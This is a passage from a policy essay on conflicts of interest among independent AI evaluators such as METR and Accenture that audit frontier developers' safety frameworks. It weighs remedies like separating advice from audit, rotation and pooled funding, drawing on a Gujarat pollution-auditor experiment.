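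An evaluator has a much smaller stake if it only pointed out a defect. Someone who tells Anthropic that its research threshold has no baseline period has no reason to defend whichever baseline the company then chooses, though they might still be too pleased with any change that answers their criticism. METR was in roughly this position when it reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make to its February risk report. METR repeated its main criticism and promised another review if the public version contained further changes that affected its opinion. An unbiased reviewer would do the same, but this is only one case.

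Taken literally, the premise would exclude too many people. METR prototyped the idea behind safety frameworks, so it has some stake in all of them looking worthwhile. But barring METR from auditing anyone because of an idea it had in 2023 would waste a lot of experience. Readers should worry about an auditor's stake in a specific provision, and METR's general stake gives it no particular reason to defend Anthropic's factor of 2, or an undergraduate degree as the cut-off in a weapons threshold.

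Readers clearly need someone without a stake in the framework if they want to know whether a threshold is low enough. In a compliance review, the drafter's stake may even help, since someone who fought for a three-month testing interval will probably be annoyed if the company misses it. But if a commitment is vague, its drafter might interpret it generously to avoid admitting the flaw.

How independent an auditor needs to be also depends on how much of the evidence is public. If an evaluator publishes its tests, data and reasoning, other scientists can find its mistakes, whatever its motives. After Anthropic's redactions to the November study, readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgement, so any stake METR had would matter far more. A developer that redacts a lot therefore needs a more independent auditor.

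Finally, separating advice from auditing requires a second competent firm. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Hardly any organisation could assemble such a team. If METR advised all six companies in the White House accord and so audited none of them, the audits might go to firms that have no conflicts of interest but can't tell whether a test for hidden misalignment works.

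A narrower rule avoids most of these problems: a firm should not judge whether a provision is adequate if it wrote that provision or chose the test for it, but it can judge the rest of the framework. For Anthropic's research threshold, the rule might work like this:

| What the evaluator tells Anthropic | Can it judge the clause later? |
|---|---|
| The clause has no baseline period | Yes |
| A baseline that includes 2025 may understate the acceleration, because AI was already helping by then | Yes, if it publishes the advice |
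| Use March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline | It can check the calculation, but someone else should judge the baseline |
| Replace the clause with this paragraph | No |

The third row is awkward because the most useful advice is often that specific. Credit-rating agencies have the same difficulty when they explain a grade without recommending a fix. An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by describing two or three possible baselines and what each would have shown. Anthropic would then choose one and have to defend its choice.

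Another solution could be to let an adviser explain a clause to the auditor but have no part in the auditor's opinion on it. Similarly, on the medical guideline panels of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a panellist with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that tie affects (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

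### What the accord leaves undefined

Each of the six companies can decide how strict to be about this. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She writes that the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it reviews "deserves scrutiny", which is milder than saying the firm should not do the review.

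Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, since her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. She recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. All three would probably suit an established assessment firm better than a small research group. But anyone can check her main criticism by looking for a definition in the two-page accord.

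She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. This could easily happen under the narrower rule above. An auditor that had helped to write the biological weapons threshold might omit it from its report, and readers might assume the threshold had passed. In its report, the auditor should list every provision it helped to write and state who judged each one instead, or that nobody did.

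### Payment

An auditor that has never given advice can still be compromised by payment or by closeness to the client, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. An accounting firm whose staff have no friends at a client may still want next year's fee, and an unpaid evaluator may be reluctant to embarrass people it sees every day.

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid payment from AI companies. It takes no money from them and refuses donations made or directed by their employees who work on frontier AI. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR removes conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

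Gyges thinks METR's finances are less independent than they look, partly because METR accepts free use of companies' models, which is worth millions of dollars. METR can't turn this access into salaries without breaking its word, but it would have to cut back its research if a company withdrew the access. If METR paid for the access instead, donors' money would go to the companies it assesses.

The other objection concerns a $10 million grant to METR from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, funded that programme, and Gyges says Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but concedes this can't be proved. The connection is worth disclosing, but it gives Anthropic much less influence than paying METR a fee would, because Anthropic doesn't decide whether METR gets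 another grant.

The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has published conclusions Anthropic can't have wanted, including its criticism of the February risk report. But a paid reviewer might have reached the same conclusions, and nobody has compared paid and unpaid reviews of the same report.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is very different, and it began as ordinary business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The deal was the largest deployment of Claude Code yet and made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*.

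Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet, so it will pay for the work directly (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

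| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Anthropic | None, but free use of models | Payment for evaluations |
| Other business with Anthropic | None | A joint business group, and a very large purchase of Claude |
| What a harsh report might cost it | Access and goodwill | Access, goodwill, fees, and sales of services built on Claude |

The fee is probably a smaller problem than Accenture's other business with Claude. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. That is far below the 10% limit for credit-rating agencies. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could damage its own sales. American rules generally forbid an accounting firm from auditing a company with which it has a direct business relationship,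 apart from selling it professional services or buying its products as an ordinary customer. A joint business group would probably break that rule.

Anthropic would find Accenture harder to pressure than a charity, because Accenture is a large customer and Anthropic would lose revenue by falling out with it. The money could relieve the shortage of evaluators, which METR, with about 35 employees, can't relieve alone. Accenture also knows a lot about how businesses use AI. It would be well suited to building tests, training evaluators and advising Anthropic on its safeguards, but someone else should publicly judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

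Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and older industries. This is reasonable, because few organisations can raise donations as METR does, and a field that depended on a handful of philanthropists would have to please them instead of the companies. But the argument for paying evaluators doesn't require the company under evaluation to choose them.

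Investment from a developer's competitor can also be a problem. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, the worry would be that Goodfire is too hard on OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules, AEF-1, would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, but they don't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman, who makes this criticism, adds that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

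### Closeness

Chiodo objects to embedding auditors because they grow close to the company's employees. They get a badge and a desk, he told Krywko, and "they go to staff drinks nights on Friday night and they enjoy it". After a while the employees are almost friends, and it becomes difficult to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This can happen without a bribe or threat, and the auditor may not notice it.

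METR staff had close ties to AI companies before any of them moved into Anthropic's offices. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair for individuals but less useful for a whole organisation, because the people who understand frontier models form a small community, and many of them have worked, studied or lived together.

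Staff also move, or consider moving, between evaluators and the developers they assess. One evaluator on METR's November study was discussing a job with Anthropic, according to Bak-Coleman. METR disclosed this, but could still answer "No" to the AEF-1 checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors, because the question doesn't cover past or prospective jobs. Bak-Coleman also points to a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job.

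A job offer from an AI company may be a stronger temptation than an audit fee, because the salary and shares would go to the person writing the report rather than to the organisation. METR is vulnerable to this because, as Barnes explains, it competes directly with AI companies for staff, and those companies' pay has risen very fast.

Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent for embedding, has also had problems with supervisors getting too close to the banks. A 2009 review by finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. METR's team at Anthropic has neither the legal powers nor the government salary that those supervisors had.

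The argument for embedding auditors is that outsiders will miss too much. Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can identify blind spots the company didn't know to ask about, because they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to staff. Chiodo partly agrees. He thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

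His two points are compatible. An auditor can interview engineers for two weeks without working beside them for a year, but is unlikely to hear about a draft amendment to the safety framework in that time. Embedding is therefore more valuable for advising than for auditing. Capture also does less harm in advising, because the public doesn't rely on private advice as a verdict.

An evaluator with enough staff could split the work between two teams. One would work inside the company, collecting evidence and commenting on drafts. The other, made up of people who had never worked there, would question the first team, examine the evidence and sign the public report. METR could try this at Anthropic, although the second team would need clearance to see the same secrets. Its members might also be reluctant to contradict their colleagues, so a different organisation would be better for the second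 role if one were available.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they choose and pay. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, conducted with the regulator.

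Under the old system, audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

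The sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
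- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made most of the reduction.

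Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the central fund paid them. Their honesty therefore depended a good deal on their terms of work, so a developer can't ensure honest audits simply by hiring an auditor with a good reputation. METR's record as an unpaid critic, for instance, is weak evidence of how it would behave if Anthropic paid it.

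Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, a factory could still bribe a centrally paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings.

### How far this applies to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second. These firms had hundreds of factories to audit, so no single factory mattered much to an auditor's future. By contrast, the White House accord covers six companies, and only a handful of evaluators understand their models well. Even if a government agency assigned the auditors, each would expect to audit the same companies again soon, and might not want to annoy people who could make its next visit difficult.

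Random assignment could also give a subject to an auditor without the right expertise. METR might have to judge a biological weapons threshold, and SecureBio the threshold for automated research. The agency would have to decide which auditors were qualified for each subject before drawing lots, and some subjects might have only one. The agency could still take the choice away from the developer, which is probably more important than making the choice random.

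Repeat checks, in which a second team measures the same factory chimney, would transfer more easily to AI. If an auditor reported the results of 40 tests, another evaluator could pick eight at random and run them again on the same version of the model. The developer would only need to keep that version available for a few weeks. This would catch invented or careless results, but not a bad judgement about whether a company is right to call severe misalignment "very unlikely".

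The factories presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on the more accurate reports. The regulator could fine a factory, close it or have its electricity disconnected, and it imposed penalties fairly often. An AI developer in the United States faces nothing similar yet, so more truthful audits might change its behaviour less.

The Gujarat auditors also checked readings against limits that others had set. The experiment doesn't show whether centrally paid auditors would criticise the limits, or whether they can fairly judge their own advice. They recommended pollution controls to the factories they audited, and still reported far more truthfully under the new rules. But because the researchers redrew the assignments in the second year, probably few auditors returned to a factory that had followed their advice.

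Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI evaluators are also unlikely to be as corrupt as the Gujarat auditors who skipped the measurements, so there may be less bias to remove. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI audits, and it would be hard to learn much from an experiment on six companies. The Gujarat results are a good reason to think that a developer shouldn't both choose and pay its auditor, but they are weaker evidence that any particular replacement would work.

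### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main threat it reduces | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms for advice and audit | Self-review | Few firms can do either job |
| Cooling-off periods | Past and future jobs | A long ban would exclude most experts |
| Rotation | Closeness, and the wish to be rehired | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems |
| Pooled funding | Payment | The companies might control the pool |
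| Published recommendations | Self-review, by exposing it | Redactions can hide the advice |
| Criticism without drafting | Self-review | The advice may be too general to use |

Using separate firms to advise and audit would be the cleanest solution, but there aren't yet enough of them. For now, evaluators could divide a framework by subject. SecureBio could advise a developer on its biological threshold while METR advised on automated research, and independent specialists in each subject could judge the results. METR could also advise one company and audit another. But if it advised Google on the same clause it was auditing at Anthropic, part of the conflict of interest would return, because METR would want its own formula to look good at both companies.

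Cooling-off periods have to be short. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months, which Bak-Coleman cites as normal practice. Disclosing interests for that long would be easy, but a ban of that length would exclude almost everyone who has ever worked on a safety framework inside a company, because 48 months before December 2026 is nine months before Anthropic published the first one. American law uses one year in a similar case: an accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. AI evaluators could copy this rule, and could also take anyone who starts job talks with a company off its audit the same day.

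The three-year limit on auditing the same factory didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat, probably because the next auditor also wanted to please the factory. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of audit firms when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the Act required only the partners in charge of an audit to change every five years. Rotating people would suit embedded teams too. METR could replace two of its six people at Anthropic every four months, so that nobody stayed longer than a year and the team never lost all its knowledge at once.

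Pooled funding would be cheap. At roughly $1 million per audit at assurance level 2, auditing all six companies every year would cost about $6 million, or 3% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest through the Accenture partnership. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members and providing the first instalment. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body. If it also chose the auditors, an evaluator that had upset one member would risk losing work from all of them. An AI fund would need someone as independent of the companies it audits as the researchers who assigned the auditors in Gujarat.

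Publishing an auditor's recommendations lets readers watch for bias in its later audits, though the auditor still has a stake in its own advice. If METR recommended a baseline in January and called it excellent in December, other scientists could scrutinise the second statement. Publication helps even when one organisation has to both advise and audit because nobody else can. It doesn't help if the developer can redact the recommendation, so the contract should let the auditor publish at least the advice and the name of the clause it concerns.

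Auditors who criticise without drafting keep most of their independence, and a developer can arrange this with a single firm. The drawback is that the developer may have to guess what would satisfy the auditor. If it needs a draft, for instance because its own staff have twice failed to write a workable definition, it can ask a different evaluator to write that one paragraph. Finding an evaluator for a few days' work is easier than finding a second full audit team. The six companies could put the rule against drafting and the right to publish recommendations into the contracts they sign this month, without waiting for a law or a fund.
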